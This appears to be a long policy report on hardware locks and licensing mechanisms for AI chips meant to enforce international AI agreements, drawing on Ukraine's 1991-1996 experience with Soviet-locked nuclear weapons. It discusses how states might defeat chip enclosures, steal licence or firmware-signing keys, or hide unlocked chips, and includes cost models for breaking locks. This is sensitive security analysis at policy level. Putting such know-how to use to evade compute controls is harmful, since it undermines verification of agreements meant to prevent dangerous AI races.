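Aarne and Petrie propose joint oversight of production. Representatives of each major bloc would be present in the factory, separate organisations would test the processors, and customers would receive devices at random so that nobody could direct a bad batch to a chosen buyer. Inspectors would also examine about one in a thousand finished devices in detail. If a saboteur had altered 1,000 devices, the inspectors would have a 63 percent chance of examining at least one of them, but they would still have to recognise the alteration.

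If the rivals could not trust a common supplier, each bloc could contribute its own guarantee processor, and the chip would run only when the two agreed. Neither bloc could secretly loosen the rules, but either could stop the chip by making its processor disagree. Petrie and Aarne describe a version with three processors from different manufacturers, in which the majority decides. This would prevent one faulty or rigged processor from stopping the chip, as long as the manufacturers of the other two were not colluding. The enclosures could also be duplicated, with one inside another. Aarne and Petrie suggest that duplication might raise the cost of security from 5 to 10 percent of the chip's price, which they consider tolerable.

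The United States would also have to agree to share control, a concession that the original PALs did not require. It now has more influence over the supply of advanced chips than any rival, and a key it held alone would give it more power than one signature among several.

### Who would inspect it?

An inspection agency would need access to more than the flexHEG devices. Aarne and Petrie propose that it also register data centres, chip factories, some chipmaking machines, and powerful chips that lack the device. Otherwise a state could obey every rule on its registered chips and train a forbidden model on unregistered ones. They expect national intelligence agencies to help by looking for secret data centres, much as they have looked for undeclared nuclear sites.

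Repairs would make the inspectors' work harder, because data-centre technicians need to open equipment when a part fails, and a state could use a repair to disguise tampering. Operators could avoid some repairs by putting spare chips in each enclosure and keeping it closed when a chip failed. Failed devices would still have to go to a facility that inspectors trusted to destroy them.

Some chips would also go missing, and a state could falsely report that a shipment had disappeared after sending it to a secret data centre. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the signatories could refuse to renew the operating licences of missing chips. The hidden chips would then stop working, unless the state had found a way around the licence check, while a state that had really lost its chips would lose nothing more. So even an agreement based mainly on inspection might need a lock for chips that the inspectors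 could not find.

### What happens when a state withdraws?

A state leaving a verification-based agreement can do roughly what North Korea did. It can stop providing signed statements, send the inspectors home and keep using its chips. Under a ruleset-based agreement, expelling the inspectors does not remove the rules from the chips. To escape the rules, the state must bypass or replace the devices. If the other signatories stop extending its firmware, its chips will eventually shut down.

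Despite this apparent advantage of binding rules, Aarne and Petrie conclude that verification would probably be more stable. If one state openly abandons a verification-based agreement or is caught cheating, the others can respond at once because their own chips are unrestricted. Under binding rules, a state might spend years secretly developing a bypass and then use it on all its chips while its rivals' chips were still locked and would take time to free. If it also had a veto over changes to the rules, it could stop its rivals from loosening them legally.

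Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to estimate when cheating would be worthwhile. They give continued cooperation a value of 1, and treat losing an AI race as just as bad as a catastrophe that harms both sides, with a value of 0. Cheating first is unattractive if:

value of winning × chance of avoiding catastrophe × chance of winning < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and an uncontrolled race has a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, a state should cooperate unless cheating first gives it more than a 74 percent chance of winning. If winning is worth 2, that threshold falls to about 56 percent, so even a modest head start could make cheating attractive. These values are assumptions, but the calculation shows why early detection matters, because the cheater's lead is smaller the sooner other states learn of the violation.

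The model also assumes that the other side responds as soon as it detects cheating. The response to North Korea was slower and less effective, partly because a military attack risked a terrible war. In an AI agreement, the other parties could at least abandon the limits too, which would reduce the cheater's advantage but restart the race that the agreement was meant to prevent.

A state with its own chip factories could also leave the agreement gradually, by making new chips without the device. Signatures would not prevent this, although building enough chips would take time and the other signatories might notice. In April 2025, Aarne and Petrie wrote that no state had a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips, and suggested that the signatories might keep it that way. Each would then depend on the others for parts or machinery, and could not easily replace its locked chips.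 But Ansari warns that chip manufacturing is starting to spread to more countries, and that the mechanisms most useful for a treaty may take six to eight years or more to develop and deploy. By then, some of the states the device was meant to bind might be able to make chips without it.

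## Ukraine, 1991 to 1996: a state holding weapons locked by another

To defeat a lock, a state needs the locked hardware, engineers who understand it, and time. Ukraine had the first two when the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991. One of the world's largest nuclear arsenals was on its territory, and its factories had built some of the missiles and probably many of the locks. The launch codes stayed in Moscow. West Germany and Turkey had also hosted weapons under another state's control, but they had not helped build those weapons, and American guards stayed with the warheads. Ukraine is therefore the closest historical test of whether withholding the codes can bind a state that has both the weapons and the expertise.

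### What Ukraine held and what Moscow kept

At the end of 1991 there were more than 4,500 nuclear weapons in Ukraine, according to Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues (2025), in *The Disintegration of the USSR*, a published discussion of a book by the historian Mariana Budjeryn. Only Russia and the United States had more. By May 1992 the tactical weapons had gone to Russia, which left about 1,900 strategic warheads, 176 intercontinental missiles and 44 long-range bombers. The missiles carried 1,240 of the warheads:

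- 130 SS-19 missiles × 6 warheads = 780
- 46 SS-24 missiles × 10 warheads = 460

Most of the other warheads were for the bombers' cruise missiles. Counts of these warheads range from 588 to more than 1,000 (Budjeryn, *Non-Proliferation and State Succession*, 2022).

Ukraine formally had a say in using these weapons. The former Soviet republics had formed a loose association, the Commonwealth of Independent States, with a joint military command. The leaders of Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan were to decide together on any nuclear strike, over a special telephone line. But only the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, and the joint commander, Marshal Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, could authorise a launch. Yeltsin also allegedly signed a secret decree allowing him to skip the consultation in an emergency (Sinovets and Budjeryn, 2017, in *Interpreting the Bomb*). The joint command ended in June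 1993, and Russia took sole charge.

*The Soviet Nuclear Weapon Legacy* (De Andreis and Calogero, 1995) describes how the codes worked. The president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff each had a briefcase that supplied part of a permission code. Even after the commanders of the missile forces had the complete code, launch crews needed further codes to unblock their missiles. A crew had three tries to enter a twelve-digit key before the system locked it out. An unauthorised attempt also alerted a command post near Moscow, which could deactivate the missiles.

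Ukraine controlled almost everything else. It governed the territory, paid the troops and, from 1992, ran the warhead stores. Budjeryn's book said that three central stores remained under Moscow's control. Steven Pifer, an American diplomat who worked on the negotiations, remembered Ukrainian officials saying otherwise in 1993, and retired Russian officers later told him the officials were right. In her reply in Pifer and colleagues, Budjeryn accepts the correction, citing the memoir of a general who commanded one of Ukraine's two missile bases. The Russian officers told Pifer they had trusted their Ukrainian counterparts because they had served together in the Soviet missile forces.

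Ukraine's leaders could probably have given their engineers a warhead to study without fighting anyone for it. Russia could have tried to recover the warhead, but only by attacking a newly independent country.

### Kravchuk's spoken code

President Leonid Kravchuk worried more about Russia firing the missiles than about firing them himself. He asked at a press conference why Ukrainians should suffer retaliation for a decision made elsewhere. He wanted a "blocking button" that would let him stop a launch from Ukrainian soil. In April 1992 Yakiv Aizenberg, who directed a missile-guidance company in Kharkiv, told him that engineers could not build one into the command system without Russia's consent. A week later the Ukrainian parliament, the Rada, still ordered the development of "technical means" to prevent a launch.

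By September Kravchuk had a substitute, a spoken code he shared with General Volodymyr Mikhtyuk, who commanded the missile army in Ukraine. Unless Kravchuk gave him the code, Mikhtyuk was not to carry out a launch order from Moscow. Ukrainian officials told American diplomats that a launch required Kravchuk's positive approval. Pifer thought this contradicted Budjeryn's account of a merely procedural veto, but Budjeryn replies that the approval and the spoken code were the same thing.

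Unlike with a PAL, no hardware checked the code. If Mikhtyuk had decided to obey Moscow, nothing in the missiles would have stopped him. Kravchuk's code worked more like the authentication codes in an American launch order.

It was uncertain whether Mikhtyuk, the commander of the missile army, was loyal to Ukraine. According to Budjeryn, the top missile commanders in Ukraine stayed under their old Soviet oath until early 1994, and De Andreis and Calogero report that he swore allegiance to Ukraine on 21 January that year. Ukrainian officials had told Pifer that everyone outside the Black Sea Fleet took the oath in 1992, and Pifer does not know how to reconcile the accounts. If the later date is right, Kravchuk's veto depended for over a year on an officer who had not sworn loyalty to Ukraine. In February 1992, other servicemen sided with Russia by flying six bombers from a Ukrainian base to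 Belarus, supposedly for training, and then on to Russia. The aircraft never came back.

Even a general loyal to Ukraine might not have been able to prevent a launch. De Andreis and Calogero write that the Soviet system let the top leadership bypass lower commanders and fire land-based missiles directly. If this worked for the missiles in Ukraine, Moscow could have launched them without Mikhtyuk. They add that Ukraine could still have impeded a launch with a crude physical obstacle, such as a truck parked on the roof of a silo.

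Russia had a reason to refuse Kravchuk a proper blocking device. Ukrainian engineers would have had to work on the locks to install it, and what they learned could have brought them closer to being able to launch the missiles themselves. Higgins (1993) reports in *Zealot for the bomb defends Ukraine*, a newspaper interview with a Ukrainian general, that this possibility worried both Washington and Moscow.

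### The engineers and the locks

The general was Volodymyr Tolubko, a member of the Rada who had commanded a nuclear missile division and now ran a military university in Kharkiv. He said his 640 scientists, together with Ukraine's military industry, could solve "any complex technical task", including defeating the locks. When Higgins asked whether such work was under way, Tolubko refused to comment. He was campaigning for Ukraine to keep the weapons, so he had reason to exaggerate, but his confidence had some basis because his university included one of the four Soviet schools that trained officers to launch nuclear missiles.

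Kharkiv also had the Monolit factory. Higgins says it made electromagnetic locks for warheads, while De Andreis and Calogero say it built the PALs for Soviet ballistic missiles. Sinovets and Budjeryn say more broadly that it made hardware for the missile command system, including devices that blocked unauthorised access. The difference matters because someone who replaces a lock in the launch system may still face another inside the warhead. The locks were designed in St Petersburg, so the people who made them in Kharkiv may not have known everything about how they worked.

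Ukraine also had a plant in Dnipropetrovsk that built the SS-24 and the SS-18, one of the main missiles in Russia's arsenal. Aizenberg's company, Khartron, had designed guidance for the SS-18. But Soviet planners had divided the work between the republics, so no weapon left in Ukraine was entirely Ukrainian.

| Weapon | Ukraine's advantages | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| SS-24 missile | Ukraine built it and could service it | Russian guidance and locks; could not hit targets closer than 2,000 to 2,700 km |
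| SS-19 missile | Guidance and locks largely made in Ukraine; could reach Moscow | Missile built in Russia; toxic liquid fuel; service life due to end in 1998 |
| Cruise missile for bombers | Weak locks; missiles and bombers in Ukrainian hands | Targeting information removed; no satellite data to replace it |

Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman officer, thought Ukraine's easiest option was to build new guidance and blocking devices for the SS-24. With the lock replaced, Ukraine would not have needed Moscow's code. But the missile would have been an odd deterrent against Russia, because it could not be used against the cities and bases of European Russia, where most of the obvious targets were.

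The cruise missiles suited Ukraine better. Blair dismissed their PALs as "just gimmicks designed to buy time", and the missiles sat only about a mile from the runways. But the Soviet military had long kept them with their target and guidance data removed. Programming new targets required precise satellite maps that Ukraine didn't have, so breaking the locks would have been of limited use.

The weapons had further safeguards that a thief would have to understand. Some Soviet missiles checked their course against the stars and blew themselves up if they strayed too far. Ukrainian engineers would have had to change or remove this system before aiming such a missile at a new target. At least some warheads, like American ones, would arm only during a normal flight. It is unclear whether Soviet warheads had a tamper response like that of later American ones, or how well it would have worked against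 people from the factory that made the locks.

### How long would it have taken?

The shortest published estimate, six months to a year, came from unnamed senior Russian military officers. They told TIME that Ukraine was making every effort to break the codes, particularly those for its cruise missiles and gravity bombs. The officers may have had good technical information, since their own side had designed the system. But they also wanted Western governments to press Ukraine to disarm, so an alarmingly short estimate served their interests.

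*Ukraine's nukeless fate*, a Euromaidan Press article sympathetic to the view that Ukraine should have kept its weapons, gives a longer estimate of 12 to 18 months for both breaking the codes and gaining complete operational control. It attributes this estimate only to "Western analysts". The article also cites a memo by James Woolsey, later director of the CIA, who concluded that Ukraine's military industry could support a nuclear-armed state. That conclusion did not address how long the codes would hold.

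Sinovets and Budjeryn give a range of 6 to 18 months for Ukraine to gain launch control, citing two 1993 analyses by Martin DeWing and William Kincade, but do not explain the calculation. The "Western analysts" may be DeWing and Kincade, so there could be fewer independent estimates than there seem to be.

These figures make sense only as estimates of how long engineers would need to bypass or replace the locks, not of how long it would take to guess a twelve-digit code in three tries. Nobody ever checked the estimates against a real attempt.

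But if these estimates are roughly right, the codes did not protect the arsenal long enough to explain why Ukraine gave it up. Kravchuk claimed administrative control of the strategic forces in April 1992. If he had ordered an attempt to get past the locks that month, Ukraine would have finished by October 1993 even on the longest estimate. Ukraine did not agree on terms for giving up the strategic warheads until January 1994, and the last ones left the country in mid-1996.

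### The weapons that may have had no locks

Tactical weapons were a more urgent problem. Ukraine had 2,600 to 2,900 of them in 1991, including artillery shells, mines and bombs, and most were small enough to move easily. Budjeryn wrote in her book that all of them had PALs. Polina Sinovets, in Pifer and colleagues, doubts it. General Yevgeny Maslin, who ran the Russian directorate responsible for nuclear weapons from 1992, said that Russia's nuclear forces were not fully equipped with PALs until 1993. Sinovets infers from this that the tactical weapons in Ukraine probably had none, or that Russian officials could not be sure they had any. Budjeryn now treats the question as open. De Andreis and Calogero cite a Russian analyst who had written that old tactical warheads had unreliable mechanical locks or none.

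The Soviet military had started moving tactical weapons back to Russia from outlying regions in the late 1980s, and in December 1991 Ukraine agreed that those still in Ukraine would leave by July 1992. In February 1992 Kravchuk halted the shipments about halfway through. He said he had no assurance that Russia was destroying the warheads, but he was also angry about Russian claims to Crimea and the Black Sea Fleet. According to an American intelligence report that Sinovets quotes, Russian officials threatened that the remaining weapons "may be destroyed at their current locations".

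Shipments resumed in April and finished in early May, ahead of schedule. Budjeryn attributes the resumption to an agreement between Kravchuk and Yeltsin that let Ukrainians observe the dismantling. Sinovets writes that Ukraine's defence ministry, still under heavy Russian influence, resumed the transfers without the consent of civilian leaders. If she is right, the government held these weapons in name only, since it could not stop its own officers from sending them away.

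Russia was taking the weapons back instead of trusting the locks, as American officials later considered doing at Incirlik. The tactical weapons left within five months of Ukraine's independence, while the strategic missiles, which had long codes and cable links to Moscow, stayed for years.

### The bargain of 1994

The strategic weapons took longer partly because Ukraine and Russia disagreed about who owned them. Ukraine said in December 1992 that it owned the components of every warhead on its soil, including those already sent to Russia, although it did not seek the power to use them. Russia answered that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognised five nuclear states and had no category for temporary owners. American officials avoided the argument. They accepted that Ukraine was entitled to the commercial value of the uranium in the warheads, and treated the missiles and bombers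 as if they belonged to Ukraine.

Ukraine used the weapons as leverage. In November 1993 the Rada ratified the START treaty on reducing strategic arms, but with thirteen conditions. It agreed to eliminate only 36 percent of the delivery vehicles and 42 percent of the warheads, and it rejected an earlier promise to join the NPT promptly. It wanted security guarantees and money before going further. Washington and Moscow refused to recognise the ratification as valid.

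Two months later, on 14 January 1994, Kravchuk, Yeltsin and President Bill Clinton signed the Trilateral Statement in Moscow. Ukraine would send its strategic warheads to Russia for dismantling. Russia would dilute the uranium and send back an equivalent amount as fuel for Ukraine's power stations. The fuel was worth an estimated $1 billion, and the United States would help pay for it. An unpublished annex extended compensation to the tactical weapons. The United States would also pay to destroy the missiles, silos and bombers. Once Ukraine joined the NPT, the United States, Russia and Britain would give it security assurances.

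Ukraine and Russia did not trust each other, so they exchanged warheads for reactor fuel in stages. Within ten months Ukraine had to send at least 200 warheads to Russia and remove all the warheads from its SS-24 missiles. By late 1994 it had shipped 360, and Russia had supplied 100 tonnes of fuel, for which the United States had advanced $60 million.

The Rada voted to join the NPT in November 1994. On 5 December, Ukraine, Russia, Britain and the United States signed the Budapest Memorandum, which repeated the security assurances. The signatories promised to respect Ukraine's borders, to refrain from force and economic coercion, and to consult if questions arose about these commitments. The memorandum specified no penalty for breaking these promises. Ukraine had asked for guarantees, and its own translation used that word, but American officials would give only "assurances". Ukraine first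 called for consultations in March 2014, when Russian troops were seizing Crimea.

### Why Ukraine gave the weapons up

There is little evidence that Ukraine gave up the weapons because it could not use them. Kravchuk told researchers that the government had never seriously considered taking independent control of them. So did Yuriy Kostenko, the minister who led the Rada's working group on disarmament and argued for keeping some missiles. General Anatoliy Lopata, a former chief of Ukraine's general staff, said nobody had asked his staff to work on it. These men had reasons to present Ukraine as responsible, but they disagreed about much else, and no document has contradicted them. Russian and American intelligence reportedly detected attempts to interfere with the command system in 1993, but Sinovets and Budjeryn found those reports hard to corroborate or to distinguish from Russian efforts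 to raise the alarm.

Even if Ukraine never tried to defeat the locks, they may have influenced it earlier by making the weapons less worth having. Volodymyr Vasylenko, a diplomat who helped draft Ukraine's 1990 declaration of sovereignty, gave this as part of the reason for its promise to become non-nuclear. He said the technology and control systems would keep any nuclear force in Ukraine tied to Russia's, so Ukraine could not be fully independent. A missile that only Moscow could fire also made Ukraine a target. John Pender, the State Department lawyer, had predicted in 1961 that a lock would remove an ally's motive for seizing a weapon. The codes seem to have given Ukraine a motive to get rid of weapons it already held.

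An episode from 1994 supports this reading. Lopata recalled that a Russian deputy defence minister, General Boris Gromov, offered to leave the strategic forces in Ukraine under Russian operational control, while giving Ukraine the ability to block a launch. Kravchuk had wanted this veto two years earlier. Some Ukrainian generals liked the idea, but the foreign ministry stopped it. The ministry had objected to Tolubko's 1993 proposal for a joint force on the grounds that Moscow would demand a political and military alliance in return.

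Ukraine lacked more than the codes. It mined uranium but could not enrich it, and it could not produce plutonium for weapons or build new warheads. The existing warheads would last perhaps five to ten years and needed Russian maintenance in the meantime. In 1993 Ukraine's space agency concluded that the country could build an enrichment plant, a warhead factory and a guidance system for the SS-24 missile, at a cost of about $3 billion. The foreign ministry expected to spend another $400 million to $500 million a year on reprocessing material from expired warheads. Ukraine had some leverage over maintenance because Russia needed its help with Russian SS-18 missiles, but it could not quickly build the nuclear facilities it lacked.

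Sinovets and Budjeryn do not think this is a sufficient explanation, because India, Pakistan and North Korea started with less than Ukraine and built weapons despite poverty and foreign hostility. They argue that Ukraine's leaders lacked, above all, the habit of thinking about nuclear weapons as a deterrent. Even Tolubko, almost the only prominent advocate of a nuclear deterrent, wanted to operate the missiles jointly with Russia and deter the United States.

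Fear of isolation is better documented. In February 1993 the foreign ministry warned Ukraine's leaders that keeping the weapons would make the country a violator of the non-proliferation regime, and it later warned of sanctions. Ukraine was in no condition to withstand sanctions, because its economy was collapsing, it needed loans from the International Monetary Fund, and its nuclear power stations, which supplied about 30 percent of its energy, ran on Russian fuel. Western governments had also required the new states to commit to joining the NPT in return for recognition.

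Kravchuk complained in April 1993 that Moscow and Washington were together twisting his arms, according to Euromaidan Press. Threats alone had not produced an agreement by then, and De Andreis and Calogero give more credit to a change in American policy that autumn. Washington had been withholding aid until Ukraine disarmed. Once it began providing aid first, negotiations moved quickly. In March 1994 Clinton doubled American assistance to $700 million, half for economic reform and half for disarmament.

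Public opinion explains Ukraine's 1990 non-nuclear pledge better than its later decision to disarm. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster turned many Ukrainians against everything nuclear and helped produce the pledge. But in one 1993 poll, 45 percent favoured nuclear status and 35 percent favoured disarmament, and the Rada still voted to disarm in 1994.

Belarus and Kazakhstan offer a partial check on these explanations. Both also had missiles that only Moscow could launch, and both gave them up. Belarus did so with hardly any argument, Kazakhstan after a few months of manoeuvring, and Ukraine after nearly three years. The codes were much the same in all three countries, so they cannot explain the difference. Relations with Russia probably explain more, since Belarus and Kazakhstan were on good terms with Moscow while Ukraine feared for its territory. Ukraine also had the strongest missile industry,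 and so the most to bargain with.

The codes probably helped mainly by giving diplomats time. In 1992 and 1993 Ukraine could not use the strategic missiles in a crisis over Crimea, so Russia had less reason to seize or destroy them, and the United States could negotiate slowly. Diplomats used those two years to find terms that Ukraine would accept. Without the codes, the dispute might have gone more like the one over the tactical weapons, with Russian threats and a rush to remove the warheads.

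No serious attempt to break the codes is documented, so it is still unknown how long they would have lasted against a determined Ukrainian government. The records most likely to reveal an attempt are in Ukraine's defence ministry, and Budjeryn could not obtain them.

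## Whether chips can be secured against the state that holds them

A government that seized a data centre full of licensed AI chips would be in much the same position as Ukraine was with its Soviet missiles. It would have the hardware, plenty of time and no foreign guards to interrupt it, and a rich country would also have a semiconductor laboratory. But a chip's lock serves a different purpose from a warhead's and can fail in different ways.

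### How a chip differs from a warhead

| | Nuclear weapon | AI chip |
|---|---|---|
| Number | About 1,900 strategic warheads in Ukraine in 1992 | Sometimes more than 100,000 for one AI developer |
| Guarding | Usually the owning state's troops | The holder's own staff |
| Period of use | Years in storage, then a single use | Daily use for about three years |
| Cost of a failed attempt | A ruined warhead, and perhaps scattered plutonium | A ruined chip worth tens of thousands of dollars |
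| Secrecy of design | Classified | A trade secret, but a buyer can take the chip apart |
| How soon a break is noticed | The owner usually soon knows that a weapon is missing | Possibly never |

One unlocked chip is worth far less than one stolen warhead, which helps the defender. But chips are also numerous enough for an attacker to practise on. Ruining 1,000 chips at $30,000 each would cost a laboratory $30 million, which a large state could easily afford, whereas few states could spare 1,000 warheads.

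Chips also become obsolete quickly. O'Gara and colleagues put the working life of an AI chip at about three years, and suggest that makers could repair known flaws in each new generation, so that attackers would have to start again. If engineers needed 18 months to defeat the lock, the longest published estimate for Ukraine, half of the chip's working life would be over. But O'Gara and colleagues also warn that the tools for examining and altering chips are getting cheaper and easier to obtain. A chip may therefore be less secure when a government seizes it than when it left the factory.

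A state might also break the lock on its chips without being noticed, because an unlocked chip can stay in its rack, whereas a stolen warhead leaves an empty vault. The office that issues operating licences might notice if a data centre stopped requesting renewals while still drawing power, but a careful state would keep requesting licences it no longer needed.

### Where a chip keeps its secrets

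A locked chip depends on several secrets, and the most valuable ones are not in the chip.

The secret inside an AI chip is its private key, which the chip uses to sign statements about its location or software. According to Ansari, Nvidia fuses keys into its H100 chips at the factory. O'Gara and colleagues explain that an owner who copied this key to another device could have that device answer the location servers from a permitted country while the real chip ran elsewhere. But if every chip has its own key, the owner has to extract each one separately.

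The maker keeps a second private key for signing firmware. When the chip starts up, it checks that the maker has signed its firmware, a process known as secure boot. The chip needs only the matching public key, which cannot produce new signatures. Anyone with this private key could sign firmware that skips the licence check, and every chip that trusts the key would accept it.

The licence issuer has a private key of its own. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes how it could work:

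1. The chip generates a random number, and its owner sends the number to the issuer.
2. The issuer uses its private key to sign a licence that is valid only for that number.
3. The chip checks the signature with the issuer's public key, which the factory has wired into its circuits.
4. If the signature is valid, the chip adds to the allowance of computation that its meter counts down.

The random number prevents the holder from using the same licence twice. Switching the chip off sets the allowance to zero, so the holder cannot save it for later. Taking the chip apart would not let the holder write licences, because the chip never contained the issuer's private key. Bellovin similarly inferred that a thief could not recover a PAL's codes from the lock.

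This makes the issuer's key the obvious target. A state with 100,000 chips could use a stolen key to write licences for all of them, whereas opening one chip would free only that chip. Petrie acknowledges that such a theft would completely bypass the off-switch. He suggests requiring several independent parties to sign each licence, and using different keys for different batches of chips. With a separate key for each batch of 5,000, one stolen key would unlock 5 percent of the state's chips.

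Using separate keys is harder if the factory wires the public key into the chip's circuits, as Petrie recommends. The circuits are printed from a set of stencils called masks, and chips printed from the same set have the same wiring, so a new key would need at least one new mask. The wiring also makes it hard to recover from the theft of a private key, because the issuer cannot replace the matching public key in chips it has already sold. The factory could vary keys more easily by writing them into each chip after printing, but Petrie prefers wiring because it gives people less opportunity to load the wrong key.

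The issuer also has to avoid losing its key, because if an attacker destroyed every copy, nobody could write new licences and all the chips would stop permanently. Petrie therefore recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. Each backup also has to be guarded, like the PAL codes that the United States stored at its air bases.

A key that is unique to each chip may still protect firmware that all the chips share. Petrie and Aarne discuss an enclosure that would lose its key when someone opened it, leaving the chip unable to decrypt the firmware it needs to run. But a state that obtained one decrypted copy could use it on all its chips, and a single disloyal employee of the maker could supply that copy.

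### Who can order a signature

If a government can order a company to sign software, it does not need to steal the company's signing key. The FBI sought such an order in 2016 to open an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. The phone could erase its data after too many wrong guesses at the passcode, much as a PAL locks up. The FBI wanted software without this protection, but the phone would run only software that Apple had signed. A judge ordered Apple to help, and Apple contested the order. The FBI then withdrew the case because an outside party had found another way into the phone, so the courts never settled whether Apple had to sign.

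The same question would arise with AI chips. American companies design most of the leading ones, and Congress could pass a law requiring them to sign. China's government has similar power over Huawei, which designs its own AI chips. Taiwan's government has authority over the main factory, but the factory can make the chips without the signing key.

A foreign state with American chips could not lawfully order the designer to unlock them. It might threaten to shut the company out of its market or pressure its local staff, though a company that kept its keys in the United States would be better able to resist. Otherwise, the state would have to steal a key, recruit an insider or defeat the hardware. An American-held key could therefore bind another state as long as the key stayed secret and the hardware remained secure, but it would not bind the United States even if the hardware were perfect.

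Taking the right to approve firmware away from the maker would weaken a government's hold over the keys. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of how states could check each other's AI development, suggests that the maker might transfer this right to an agreed verifier. The verifier would have to be beyond the reach of any one government and able to read the maker's code closely enough to find a hidden flaw, and the maker would still design the next chip.

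### What tamper protection can do today

If the keys stay secret, the holder has to attack the chips themselves. O'Gara and colleagues call a device tamper-proof if no relevant attacker has the skill and money to tamper with it. The same enclosure could therefore be tamper-proof against a smuggler but only tamper-resistant against a state.

The usual benchmark is FIPS 140, an American government standard for devices that protect cryptographic keys. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with the highest rating, sold by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. The makers publish little about their defences. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, notes that the current standard, FIPS 140-3, was not written explicitly with state attackers in mind. Even the highest rating is therefore weak evidence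 that a device could withstand a national laboratory.

Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today. They find it hard to estimate how much it would cost to break each additional device, which matters a great deal when the attacker needs thousands.

Ordinary commercial hardware has a worse record. Researchers with physical access have repeatedly broken secure hardware from leading companies, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports that some worked alone on small budgets. But sustained effort can improve security. Owners could often remove Apple's restrictions from iPhones in the early and middle 2010s, but by 2024 publicly known methods worked only on phones whose software was several years out of date.

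An AI chip is harder to protect than a phone or a bank card. One of Nvidia's B200 chips can give off 1,200 watts of heat, about as much as a small electric heater, so its enclosure has to release that heat while still blocking an attacker's tools. O'Gara and colleagues write that researchers have not extensively tested existing protections on such hot, fast chips, because they have mostly studied small devices such as smart cards. Security features can also slow a chip down or delay its release, which gives the maker a commercial reason to limit them.

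Data centres also need frequent repairs. Petrie and Aarne cite a Meta training run on 16,000 chips that was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or more than eight times a day. The operator would not want tamper sensors to add to these interruptions. If false alarms destroyed one chip in a thousand each year, a cluster of 100,000 would lose 100 chips a year. Making the sensors less sensitive would reduce the losses but let an attacker do more without triggering them. PAL designers had to worry about false alarms too.

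### Thousands of small locks

Petrie's off-switch would use the chip's own circuitry, rather than an enclosure, to make the chip harder to unlock. The designer would scatter thousands of small "security blocks" among the circuits that do the chip's ordinary work. Each block would check its own licence and control a simple but essential operation, such as routing data. An attacker who bypassed a few blocks would still have a faulty chip, and cutting a block out might destroy the circuit it controlled.

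The blocks would take up little space. Petrie estimates that each needs about 40,000 transistors, so:

10,000 blocks × 40,000 transistors = 400 million transistors

An Nvidia H100 has 80 billion transistors, so this is 0.5 percent of the chip.

The benefit could be large. Suppose an attacker can bypass any one block without damaging the chip 99.9 percent of the time, and has to bypass all 10,000. If the attempts are independent, then:

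chance of success = 0.999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1 in 22,000

But the attempts may not be independent. If every block is a copy of the same circuit, they all share any design flaw, and an attacker who finds one may be able to defeat all the blocks together. Petrie therefore recommends mixing several designs, including some that use different cryptography or none. This would protect against a flaw in one design, but not against a stolen licence key that all the designs accept.

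Ansari doubts that Petrie's estimate of 40,000 transistors is enough. He thinks it leaves little room for the protections that designers have had to add to smart cards and payment terminals. Even at twice the size, the blocks would use only 1 percent of an H100, so his objection may not rule them out, but nobody has shown that they would survive a serious attack. Ansari classes such off-switches as mechanisms that still need research and development.

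Petrie's design is mainly meant to stop a secret project without state backing that has a budget of around $1 billion and wants to unlock more than 10,000 chips. He treats a state that openly attacks its chips as a more ambitious case. Such a state might also have helped design or make the chips, or know of unpublished weaknesses in the cryptography.

### How long would better protection take?

Advocates of chip locks are fairly open about what is not ready. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of flexHEG is feasible, but they expect very strong physical protection to take several years and note that no existing tamper-protection standard suits AI chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls the security problems of on-chip verification "severe, unsolved" and concludes that, without a major effort, such mechanisms will probably have flaws that nobody can repair.

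*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a more optimistic assessment of limited measures. It rates tamper-evident chips as highly feasible within one to five years, where tamper evidence can come from seals and video surveillance as well as features of the chip itself. It estimates one to three years for chips that can securely sign statements. Many chips can already sign, but it is unclear how well their keys are protected against attack, so states might need new chips for this too.

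*AI Security Priorities* reports estimates that a leading firm would need 18 months to four years to develop tamper resistance against states. In January 2024, CNAS gave the same range for securing on-chip mechanisms. The newer figure may repeat the older one, but if work had been advancing quickly, the remaining time should have shrunk by July 2026.

Much of the protection has to be designed into the chip, because a data centre can add seals and enclosures later but cannot add circuits to a chip it has already bought. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed standard for protecting AI systems from the most capable states, tells buyers to agree on security features with the chipmaker before tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory.

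AI companies have reason to pay for some of this work because they want to stop foreign spies from stealing their models. But a company guarding its own models wants the protection to work, and it can hire guards, watch its technicians and report a broken seal. A lock meant to bind a state has to work even when the guards and technicians may be helping the attacker. Hardware that meets AI companies' needs could therefore still fall well short of what a treaty or an export control would require.

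### An illustrative break-even sum

Petrie and Aarne argue that a device does not need to be unbreakable if breaking it costs more than it is worth. A simple sum shows what this requires. Suppose a state spends a fixed amount *F* on research to find a way past the lock. It then spends *c* on each chip it unlocks. It has *N* chips, and each unlocked chip is worth *v* to it. Breaking the lock pays when:

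F + cN < vN

The figures below are invented for illustration. Research costs $100 million, and an unlocked chip is worth $30,000. Unlocking each chip costs $40,000 if it takes skilled work on expensive machines, or $10 if technicians only have to load altered firmware.

| Chips | Cost per chip | Total cost | Value of unlocked chips | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $40,000 | $104 million | $3 million | No |
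| 100 | $10 | About $100 million | $3 million | No |
| 100,000 | $40,000 | $4.1 billion | $3 billion | No |
| 100,000 | $10 | $101 million | $3 billion | Yes |

If the state has only 100 chips, the research costs too much to be worthwhile, however little it costs to unlock each chip afterward. If it has 100,000, whether it profits depends on the unlocking cost per chip. At $40,000 a chip, the state loses $10,000 on every chip it unlocks, on top of the research cost, so scale helps the defender. Scale helps the state if unlocking costs $10 a chip, because it recovers the research cost after about 3,300 chips and makes almost $30,000 on each one after that.

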